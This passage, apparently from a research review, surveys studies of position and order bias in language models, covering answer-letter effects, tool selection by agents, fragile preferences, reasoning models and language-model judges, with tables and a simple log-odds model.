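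Nine of the ten models now put the correct answer first more often. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's from 19.9% to 42.3%. Across all ten models, the odds of a correct answer in first place rose by a factor of 1.76. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share stayed at about 11%, and without letters it put almost half of its correct answers in third place.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the letters had been suppressing primacy. This resembles GPT-4's behaviour with symbols, but here the model writes the question and produces the options one after another instead of choosing from a list. It may write the correct answer as soon as it has the question. Their result shows that labels can change where a model puts an answer, but it is only indirect evidence about how a model picks from a finished list.

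Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2023 on complete exam questions and compared recall across the answer letters. The legal study tested much newer models, hid the questions and counted how often the models chose each position. Hiding the question leaves most models little content to go on, so other cues may have more influence than in a normal exam. Neither study ran its design on the other's models, so their disagreement about labels and positions could come from the models, the task or the measure. Together with Brucks and Toubia's results on three models, these findings suggest that the relative influence of label and position varies by model and by the labels used.

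If the options will always be labeled A to D in order, distinguishing the effect of position from the effect of label makes little practical difference, because the two always occur together. PriDe, a correction by Zheng and colleagues, therefore estimates and removes them as one. The distinction matters when someone plans to change or drop the labels, because doing so can weaken one preference and strengthen the other, as it did with GPT-4.

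### Separating position from words and sources

A model may also favour a particular word, or a text that claims to be official or new. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) separated these preferences from the effect of position in Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. Each prompt contained two short texts that recommended different words, followed by a question about which to use. For example, an older official guideline might recommend managing a project with Agile, and a newer team update might recommend Waterfall. The model had to answer with one of the two words.

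Fitch measured the log-odds of Waterfall against Agile, so a positive number means that the model favoured Waterfall. Each pair of words appeared in four prompts, which crossed the order of the texts with the word that each one recommended:

| Prompt | First text | Second text | Log-odds for Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | older guideline: Agile | newer update: Waterfall | 0.80 |
| *e*₂ | newer update: Waterfall | older guideline: Agile | 1.31 |
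| *e*₃ | older guideline: Waterfall | newer update: Agile | −0.78 |
| *e*₄ | newer update: Agile | older guideline: Waterfall | −1.33 |

The log-odds in the table follow from the average effects that Fitch reports for one version of the experiment, with Agile and Waterfall standing for all 13 pairs of words. Three equations recover the separate effects:

$$\text{word preference} = \frac{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4}{4}$$

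$$\text{source framing} = \frac{e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4}{4}$$

$$\text{position} = \frac{e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4}{4}$$

A preference for the word Waterfall raises all four numbers equally, so it remains in their average. Position and framing cancel out in that average because each helps Waterfall in two prompts and Agile in the other two. To measure framing, Fitch subtracts the numbers for prompts in which the older guideline recommends Waterfall from those in which the newer update does. To measure position, Fitch subtracts the numbers for prompts with Waterfall in the first text from those with Waterfall in the second, so a negative result means primacy, a preference for the first text.

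With the numbers in the table, the position effect is (0.80 − 1.31 + 0.78 − 1.33)/4, or −0.265. The framing effect is about 1.05, and the word preference is close to zero. A fourth combination, *e*₁ − *e*₂ + *e*₃ − *e*₄, is a check, because none of the three effects should contribute to it. Its average was 0.011.

Each result is half of the full difference. Moving the text that recommends Waterfall from second to first place raises the log-odds by about 0.53, which multiplies the odds by 1.7. Moving the recommendation from the older guideline to the newer update raises the log-odds by about 2.1, which multiplies the odds by 8.

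Changing only the order of the texts would not have separated a preference for the word Waterfall from a preference for the newer source. Averaging *e*₁ and *e*₂ removes the effect of position, but Waterfall comes from the newer update in both prompts. In a pilot without the full crossing, word preferences produced a false difference of 1.58 in log-odds, about six times the position effect above.

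Fitch repeated the experiment in ten conditions with different headings and sentences. Gemma favoured the first text in all ten, but the size of the effect ranged from −0.172 to −0.884. Moving a text to first place multiplied the odds of its word by between 1.4 and 5.9. The effect was largest when the texts had neutral headings and were identical except for the recommended word. Fitch therefore warns against giving a single figure for the effect of first place, since it depends on the prompt as well as the model.

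One possible cause of the primacy was a repeated phrase, such as "is Agile" in one text and "is Waterfall" in the other, which might lead the model to copy the first match. Fitch tested this by rewording the texts to remove the phrase. Primacy became stronger under neutral headings, going from −0.485 to −0.884, and did not clearly change under headings that marked the texts as official or new. Primacy also seemed stronger when the two texts used identical sentences (−0.884) than when they used different ones (−0.635), both under neutral headings and without the repeated phrase. This comparison is less secure because Fitch could swap the different sentences between the texts and average the results, but had nothing to swap when the sentences were identical.

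Framing outweighed position by about 4 to 1 in the condition shown in the table. Both the heading and the sentence marked a text as official or new in that condition, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. When the texts contained the repeated phrase, framing was about half as strong, and the ratio fell to roughly 2.5 to 1. The ratio, like the position effect, is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

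The experiment was also small, with one model and 13 pairs of English words, all from project management. Fitch excluded another pair because it failed a check in the same condition that produced the 4 to 1 ratio, although including it hardly changed the gap between framing and position. Fitch also changed the order of two texts that recommended the answers, whereas an ordinary multiple-choice prompt puts the answers themselves in a labelled list. The results show that Gemma favours the earlier of two conflicting texts, but they don't estimate how strongly it would favour option A.

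## Which position gains, and when order decides

The favoured position varies between models, although a common summary is that language models favour the first option. GPT-4 and Gemma favoured it in the experiments above, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided it in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*.

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) compared eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. They sent each model 1,000 prompts that told it to choose one option and offered only randomly generated letters. The options had no meaningful content, so the models' choices should mainly reflect position.

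With four options, the two ChatGPT models, the two Llama 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first most often. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last and also favoured the third, so even two Gemini models of the same generation differed. Adding a fifth option moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference from the first option to the fourth or fifth, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from the end of the list towards the middle.

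The same researchers also tested the models on real questions, from MMLU. When they moved the correct answers to the position each model had chosen least often, accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, 6.1 for Llama 3 8B, 3.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A single model can lean in different directions on different tasks. TypeSafe reports that its decision model, Jev, leans towards the first option. But when *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated several political science studies with Jev, the model favoured the second of two statements by 3.6 percentage points in one study and had almost no lean (0.3 points) in another. Reversing the order changed the winner for 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. The changes in the second study must have nearly cancelled out, with some favouring the first statement and others the second. Few of the changes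 were random, since repeating an identical request gave the same winner 98.6% of the time.

### Strong options and weak options

The favoured position can depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger job applicant and the best wall colour for a child's room.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés for four professions at four levels of quality. The best applicants had top degrees and major achievements, and the weakest had almost no experience. Each model also listed colours that it treated as comparable, and the researchers arranged them in four tiers. GPT-4o-mini's top tier included aqua mist and soft sky blue, and its bottom tier onyx and obsidian. The researchers checked that options from each tier usually beat those from the tier below.

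Each comparison then used options from the same tier. Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither option won consistently, and they presented every pair in both orders. The models replied with a colour or an applicant's name, so a preference for a letter such as A could not affect their choices. The table shows how often the models chose the first of two options at a temperature of 1. It includes a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only on colours.

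| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

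All seven rows start above 50% and end far below it. GPT-4o-mini always chose the first of two excellent applicants and the second of two weak ones. The tier at which the preference changed depended on the model and the task. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of several meaningless options, so a position preference measured with meaningless options does not predict what a model will do with real ones.

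The colour results use only one pair per tier for each model, so any single figure could reflect something peculiar to that pair. The résumé results show the same shift across four professions, so it is unlikely to be an accident. But the tiers may differ in more than quality. For example, the weaker résumés were probably also shorter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model compares the options with a standard learned from its training data. Options above the standard would get an extra boost, leading to primacy, and options below it would get an extra penalty, leading to recency. They add that it is unclear how this would explain the models' choices among three options.

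With two options, the second is also the last. Adding a third option separates these positions, and the models then favoured different ones. Among three third-tier colours, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle one 83% of the time and the last 14% of the time, but among the worst colours it chose the last 64% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite, choosing the last of the third-tier colours 68% of the time and the middle one of the worst colours 69% of the time. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle applicant between 82% and 92% of the time in every tier except the best.

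With second-tier colours, Llama 3 8B chose the first option 40% of the time, the second 10% and the last 49%, which resembles the serial position effect in human memory. A model's preference for the second option in a pair therefore doesn't show which position it would favour in a longer list.

### A preference gap and a bonus for coming first

A simple model with two numbers, both in log-odds, helps to explain when order changes a choice. One is the preference gap, *d*, between options X and Y, which is positive when the language model favours X. The other is the bonus, *b*, that an option gains by coming first. The log-odds of X are *d* + *b* when X comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second, which gives these probabilities:

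$$P(\text{X, when first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}} \qquad P(\text{X, when second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}$$

Moving X from second to first place raises its log-odds by 2*b*, so *b* is the same quantity as Fitch's position effect with the sign reversed. A negative *b* means that the second place has the advantage. With *b* = 1, the model predicts:

| Preference gap *d* | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Difference | Does the most likely choice change? |
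|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points | yes |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 44 points | yes |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points | no |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | no |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 2 points | no |

The most likely choice changes with the order whenever *d* is smaller in size than *b*. With a larger gap, the order still affects the probabilities, but X remains the most likely choice. The bonus is the same in every row, but its effect shrinks from 46 to 2 percentage points as the gap grows. Two studies of a language model with the same bonus can therefore report very different order effects because one used closer options.

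The same calculation can be reversed to estimate *d* and *b* from how often a model chooses each option. Claude 3 Haiku had to choose between two third-tier colours, Pale Linen and Oyster. Across both orders, it chose Pale Linen 64% of the time and whichever colour came first 20% of the time. These figures imply that it chose Pale Linen about 34% of the time when that colour came first and 94% when it came second, which correspond to log-odds of −0.66 and 2.75. Half their sum gives *d* ≈ 1.0, and half their difference gives *b* ≈ −1.7. These are rough estimates, because the 64% and 20% figures come from partly different sets of runs.

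Haiku thus had a clear preference for Pale Linen, with odds of almost 3 to 1, but an even stronger preference for whichever colour came second. At temperature 0, that stronger preference should decide the choice, and Haiku did pick the second colour at least 98% of the time. Each colour then won about half of the comparisons, so a researcher who looked only at temperature 0 could have concluded that Haiku had no preference between them.

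### Breaking ties or overriding preferences

Yin and colleagues distinguish three cases. A preference is *robust* if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0. It is *fragile* if the winner changes with the order at temperature 0 but one option wins more often over many random draws at temperature 1. If neither option wins more often, the model is *indifferent*. In the simple model, *d* is larger than *b* when the preference is robust, smaller than *b* but not zero when it is fragile, and zero when the model is indifferent.

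Fragile preferences and indifference look the same at temperature 0, so the researchers ran 600 comparisons of each pair at temperature 1. They found a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. In each set, fewer than one of the 12 pairs would be expected to show such a preference by chance. For the pairs that did, order at temperature 0 could make a model choose the option it otherwise favoured less, rather than just break a tie.

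A strong order effect can also hide a preference. The same study compared male and female applicants, swapping the résumés between them. In the second tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the first applicant 41% of the time when she was a woman and 6% of the time when he was a man, a clear preference for women. In the worst tier, it never chose the first applicant, so women and men each won half of the comparisons. GPT-4o-mini may still have preferred women there, but too weakly to overcome the advantage of second place.

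*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives an example of order effects making a model seem biased against its own writing. In experiments where models chose between human-written and model-written texts, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, which was 19.5 points below its rate for other models' descriptions. Order decided 72% of the comparisons that involved its own descriptions and only 26% of the others. A comparison decided by order counts as one win for each side, which pulls the overall rate towards 50%. Among comparisons with the same winner in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 83% of the time, 1.9 points above its rate for other models' descriptions.

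Across the 27 runs in that study, the share of comparisons that order decided ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

### Near-ties and middling accuracy

The simple model fits a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found in 2023 that reordering the options could change a language model's performance by up to 75% (summarised in Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*). According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), they suspected that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices, which are the cases with a small preference gap. Consistent with this, Ok and colleagues found that flips are more common when the two leading options have similar probabilities. How small the gap must be depends on the bonus, so a model with a large bonus could flip on a choice that was not close, while one with no bonus would not flip even on a very close choice.

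If order matters mainly when options are nearly tied, it should have little effect on an easy test, where the correct option is usually far ahead. Tamba (2026) tested this in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* by giving GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order and the temperature set to 0. Tamba could detect a position bias only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

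A calculation with made-up numbers shows why no bias shows up in the most accurate models. Suppose a model answers 50 questions under all 24 orders, gets 98% of the 1,200 answers right, and chooses A in all 24 of its errors, the most extreme bias possible. It then answers A 324 times and each of the other letters 292 times, instead of 300 times each. The chi-squared statistic for this imbalance is 2.6, far below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test would detect the bias only if the model made about 42 errors, all on A, which corresponds to an accuracy of 96.5%, close to Tamba's upper limit.

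Tamba therefore treats order bias as unmeasurable, rather than absent, when a highly accurate model shows no sign of it. This applies to all the leading models on standard MMLU. These models could still show a strong order effect on harder questions or on choices without a correct answer.

The lower limit is harder to explain. Tamba attributes it to the difficulty of processing the questions, which hides differences between subjects. The simple model predicts the opposite, since a language model with little knowledge should have many near-ties. Consistent with that prediction, Ok and colleagues found the most flips in the least accurate models. The lower limit of 60% comes from only four models and five subjects, so it may not hold elsewhere.

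### Choosing between tools

Researchers can vary the preference gap in tool choice by making two tools identical or making one useless for the task. Wang (2026) did both in *Advertising to Agents*. Each prompt contained a user's request and descriptions of two tools, and the agent had to call exactly one. Wang tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on applications such as weather forecasts, email and web search, and showed each pair of tools in both orders.

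Wang measures the order effect as the share of trials in which the agent picks a tool when that tool is listed first, minus the share when it is listed second. Both models ran at temperature 0, so each share is calculated across different versions of the tool descriptions, not across repeated random draws from the same prompt.

When the two descriptions were identical, each model picked the first tool in 86% of trials, a gap of 72 points, so order must have decided at least 72% of the pairs. The gap would have been 100 points if the tools had been exactly tied and the bonus constant. But the tools still had different names, and a preference for one name could have outweighed the bonus in some pairs.

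At the other extreme, one of the two tools could not do the job. For example, a user asked for a forecast for Nairobi, and one weather tool covered only the United States. Both models picked the capable tool every time, so the order gap was zero, even when the unsuitable tool's description was full of praise. So far, the results match the simple model, in which a bonus decides ties but has no visible effect when the preference gap is very large.

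Praise provides a test between these extremes. Wang added four vague compliments to one of two equivalent tools, such as "A favorite among developers". The table shows how often each model picked that tool:

| Model | Plain, first | Plain, second | Praised, first | Praised, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 76% | 29% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 8% | 98% | 82% |

Praise reduced the difference between first and second place from 47 points to −4 for nano, and from 78 to 16 for mini. Nano picked a praised tool in second place more often than a plain one in first place (98% against 76%). For mini, praise and first place had about the same effect.

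The size of the order effect depended on the application. Wang tested three held-out applications only after finalizing the analysis. With identical descriptions, the gap in these applications was 65 points for nano and 35 for mini. With equivalent but not identical descriptions, nano's gap fell to 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The 72-point figure is therefore not a general estimate of how much being listed first helps a tool.

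In an earlier, exploratory experiment with two neutral descriptions, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and the two GPT-5.4 models picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 21%. Sonnet also tended to avoid the first option in the legal questions. In an experiment with five tools, one of which had a sales-heavy description, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked that tool every time, whatever its position. Sonnet picked it 47% of the time.

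### Where a fixed bonus fails

The simple model assumes that first place is worth the same whatever the options are. Yin and colleagues' results contradict this, because GPT-4o-mini's bonus for first place changed from positive to negative as the applicants got weaker. A fixed bonus would also push choices towards only one position, but in one of the two political science studies, Jev's flips went in both directions.

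Wang's praise experiment allows a more direct check. If praise only increased the preference gap, it would multiply the odds of picking a tool by the same factor in either position. For nano, it multiplied them by about 5 when the tool was listed first and about 130 when it was listed second. These factors come from shares across different descriptions, so they only roughly test a model of single prompts, but the difference is very large.

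The clearest failure involved tools with a numerical limit. In one task, the user wanted to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in a single message. One email tool allowed 3 recipients and the other allowed 500. Wang attached the praise to the tool with the lower limit and recorded how often the models picked the tool that could do the task.

Across four such applications, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time, with an order gap of −71 points. So it picked the capable tool about 85% of the time when that tool came second, but only about 13% when it came first. Nano had strongly favoured the first tool when the two were identical, but here it strongly favoured the second. Mini also favoured the second tool, but its gap was only −14 points.

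Nano showed this reversal, a lean towards the second tool, even without praise, but praise made it much stronger. Without praise, nano's gap across all eleven applications was −9 points. It always picked the capable tool in the seven with limits on region or language, so the four with numerical limits must have had an average gap of about −24 points. Wang separated numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data, but the reversal also appeared in the applications kept aside, where nano's gap with praise was −58 points.

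A bonus that varies with the options can describe all these results but cannot predict them. The simple model holds up best when the preference gap is large. When one option was clearly unsuitable, order had no effect, whichever position the language model favoured elsewhere.

### Making the difference clearer

If order has less influence when the preference gap is large, presenting the relevant difference more clearly should reduce that influence. Wang tested this by replacing each tool's prose description with separate fields, one for what the tool does and one for its limit. Some versions kept the sales text in a third field, and others removed it.

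| Description | Nano picks the capable tool | Nano's order gap | Mini picks the capable tool | Mini's order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | −71 | 89% | −14 |
| Fields with praise | 75% | −48 | 87% | −26 |
| Fields only | 88% | −20 | 100% | 0 |

The fields raised nano's correct choices by 26 points, and removing the sales text added another 12 or 13. Removing the sales text also improved mini's accuracy, but the fields made no clear difference while that text was still there.

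When there was no praise, Nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials with prose and 88% with fields. It could already compare the limits fairly well in prose, so the fields worked mainly by weakening the influence of the praise. Clearer descriptions reduced Nano's dependence on order but did not remove it, since the order gap was still −20 points in the best format.

Some comparisons remained difficult. Given a 300 MB file, nano had to choose between a tool with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit. It picked the 2 GB tool 28% of the time when the descriptions were prose with praise, and 70% of the time when they contained only fields. Wang suggests that the different units made this comparison harder, but six applications with numerical limits are too few to establish the cause.

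Wang recommends that tool directories show limits in separate fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the order of tools. The experiments did not test a complete directory of this kind. They also did not test whether the information in the fields was true, which a directory would have to check.

### When the options are equal

If two tools differ only in name, picking the first does the user no harm, because the agent has to call one of them and the first is as good a choice as a random one. Yin and colleagues therefore describe tie-breaking as relatively harmless and worry instead about cases where order overrides a preference.

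Whether favoring one position is an error also depends on what the model is supposed to return. If it has to pick one of two equal options, neither choice is wrong. But a model that returns probabilities should give two identical options 50% each, so if it gives 73% to the first and 27% to the second, both numbers are wrong. Software that acts only when the probability exceeds 70% would then act on the first option only because it was listed first.

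The people behind the options may also have a stake in the result. In Wang's experiment with identical tool descriptions, the provider of the tool listed first would get 86% of the calls. A job applicant could lose to an equally good one every time because of their position in the list. Randomising the order would share the advantage fairly over many decisions, but as Yin and colleagues point out, each decision would still depend on order just as much, because only the option that benefits is randomised.

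In practice, it is hard to know whether the options are equal. A model that always picks the first of two options may be indifferent or may have a fragile preference, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which. In the simple model, order decides only when the preference gap is smaller than the bonus. This can still harm the user, because the gap measures the language model's own preference, which can be weak even when the options differ greatly for the user. For nano, the gap between an email tool that could reach 3 of 120 subscribers and one that could reach all of them was sometimes small enough for order to decide.

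## Model size and written reasoning

Larger models usually know more, so they should face fewer near-ties in which the order of the options decides the choice. Written reasoning should also reduce near-ties, by giving a model a reason to prefer one option before it chooses. Many current models are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before each answer. On tests with known answers, the best of these models show almost no order effect. But when comparing two texts of similar quality, some still reverse their choice in a large share of cases if the texts are swapped.

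### Accuracy on MMLU

Li and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of eight models on MMLU varied with the position of the correct answer. They first asked for an immediate answer, then added the words "Let's think step by step". For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, they kept the step-by-step wording and used 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects. The prompts contained no sample questions, and the models' built-in reasoning modes were off. The table gives the placement gaps in percentage points.

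| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
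| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale significantly reduces position bias, but the results for direct answers offer little support for this. Qwen3-235B has almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has five times the gap of V3.2, which has 685 billion. Across the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and gap is only −0.36. With step-by-step prompts it is −0.85, so size may help mainly when a model also writes out its reasoning, though seven models are too few to be sure.

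The step-by-step prompt shrank the gap in six of the eight models. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 points, and V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. With about 14,000 questions at each position, sampling error would produce a gap of roughly half a point, so it probably doesn't explain V3.2's increase.

The samples in other languages are about a tenth as large, so a gap of 2 points there could be chance. Many of the gaps are far larger, even though these prompts all asked for reasoning. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, which means it got at least a fifth of the questions right with the answer in one position and wrong with the answer in another. Its average gap over the four languages is 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. The large gaps are hard to attribute to any one language, since Qwen3-32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and 2.6 in Chinese, while GPT-5.2 has 6.0 in Arabic and 20.8 in Chinese.

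Li and colleagues also switched on the reasoning modes of the two DeepSeek models. V3.2's accuracy then varied less with the position of the correct answer. V4's accuracy already varied little with position, and its overall accuracy fell slightly with reasoning on, perhaps because it reasoned too long about simple questions. Li and colleagues call reasoning models "nearly immune to position bias", but their evidence comes from two models from one developer.

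### What an accuracy comparison leaves out

Reasoning can even out a model's accuracy across positions without making its answers more stable, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in Hanna and Feng's experiment. Accuracy also does not reflect switches from one wrong option to another.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gives enough detail to see part of what an average conceals. Ku put 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, to eight reasoning models, once in the original order and once shuffled. Accuracy barely changed for any of them:

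| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Questions that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

The last two are small models trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They write out full chains of thought, yet more than a quarter of their results changed, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

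Ku takes this balance as a sign that the changes were random and did not depend on position, but a model that always answered A would also produce this balance. It would be right about 20% of the time in either order, and about 16% of its results would change from right to wrong and 16% from wrong to right. Ku's counts of the letters chosen are better evidence, because they showed no general lean towards any letter. They rule out a model that always answers A, but not one that favours different positions on different questions.

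Random variation could still explain most of the changes. Ku also asked every question five times without reordering the options, and the 7B model gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of questions. On each of the other questions, at least one answer differed from the rest, so at least 4 of the 10 pairs of answers differed. Across all questions, two runs of the same prompt therefore gave different answers at least 26% of the time. Tamba objects to tests with a single shuffle because they confuse the effect of order with this kind of noise.

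The large models look stable by any of these measures, but most of them are so accurate on this test that a modest lean would not show. Ku did not shuffle the options with reasoning switched off, so the experiment does not show that reasoning made them stable.

### Choices without a correct answer

Good reasoning should lead to the same option in any order when a question has a correct answer, as on an exam, but a choice between a safe investment and a profitable one has no correct answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models two portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%. They used the log-odds of the option letters to estimate how much weight each model gave to return, to risk, and to being option A, which always came first.

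They then had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing. The first two columns of figures below show the probability of choosing option A over an equally attractive option B, calculated from the estimated bonus for option A. The last two show how much extra expected return would make up for being listed second, calculated by dividing the bonus by the weight the model gave to one percentage point of expected return.

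| Model | Chooses A when equal, no reasoning | With reasoning | Value of first place in points of return, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 93% | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 60% | 82% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 89% | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning made all four models respond more strongly to return, which alone would have made order matter less. But the advantage of being listed first grew even faster in three of them, and in Qwen3-8B it changed sign and grew in size. With reasoning, being listed first influenced Llama's choices as much as an extra 14.4 percentage points of return, although the returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%.

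Qwen's reversal is the least certain of these results. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs of portfolios with randomly drawn ones, Qwen already favoured the second option when it answered without reasoning. They suggest that written reasoning may justify an existing bias instead of correcting it, but they did not examine the reasoning texts to check. None of the four models has more than nine billion parameters, so the result may not extend to large models.

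Greater model size did not clearly reduce the bias either. When choosing between two identical portfolios without reasoning first, Llama-3.1-8B gave its favoured letter about 58% of the probability on average, and the 70-billion-parameter version gave its own about 87%. The larger model also favoured one letter more strongly under two other wordings of the prompt.

Written reasoning does not reliably reduce cognitive biases in general either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with their non-reasoning counterparts on judgement questions, limiting the reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and no model's bias reliably fell as it wrote more. The experiment covered a range of biases, so it is only indirect evidence about order.

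Answers to open policy questions can vary for reasons other than the order of options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to recommend actions for states in a crisis. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time. All five recommendations agreed on only 43% of the prompts about nuclear escalation. The models ran at temperature 1, so this figure reflects random sampling as well as option order.

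### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have a correct answer that is hard to see. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The typical description ran to about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed about 2% of those words. Models had to pick the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs, and they saw each pair in both orders. Nearly all the models reasoned at length before choosing.

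The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right 86% to 88% of the time in a single order but in both orders on only 78% to 79% of pairs. With two options, a model that is right in exactly one order must have chosen the same position twice. The number of such pairs therefore gives the flip rate:

| Model | Pairs on which the choice flipped | Share of those flips where the model had found the flaw |
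|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |

These rates are higher than they would be on a random set of pairs, because the researchers removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders. Expert reviewers also judged the planted flaw doubtful or missing in about 14% of the pairs. The models answered once per order, so some flips are random. But in most flips the model chose correctly when the sound version came first, and random variation would not produce that pattern.

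A flip might mean that the model picked the first text both times and was right once by luck. To check, Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind the correct choice in each flip and compare it with a description of the planted flaw. The last column shows how often the reasoning identified both the flaw and why it mattered. Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its flips, yet still chose the flawed version when it came first. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and a good solution in the other.

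Order also affected comparisons that the models got right both times. When the sound version came second, several models wrote longer chains of thought and reported less confidence. The effect was strongest in the Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Gemini reported high confidence on every pair. Five models also wrote more on pairs where their confidence stayed the same, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the lower confidence.

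More reasoning raised the share of pairs that a model got right in both orders, for every model with an adjustable reasoning effort. The gains were smaller at the higher settings. They could come from fewer choices that changed with the order or from fewer pairs that the model got wrong in both orders, and this measure does not distinguish the two. Choosing a better model mattered more, as Opus 5 at its lowest effort did as well as most others at their highest. Scoring each proposal separately removes the order, but it made every model less accurate, by 4 to 19 points.

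### Language models as judges

A *judge* is a language model that rates or compares texts. Researchers use judges to rank other models and select training data, often on pairs of replies with no agreed winner. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues ran over 150,000 comparisons with 15 judges. They distinguished three questions: whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether the verdict stays the same when the options swap places, and whether the changed verdicts favour one position. Later studies often report only one of these, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

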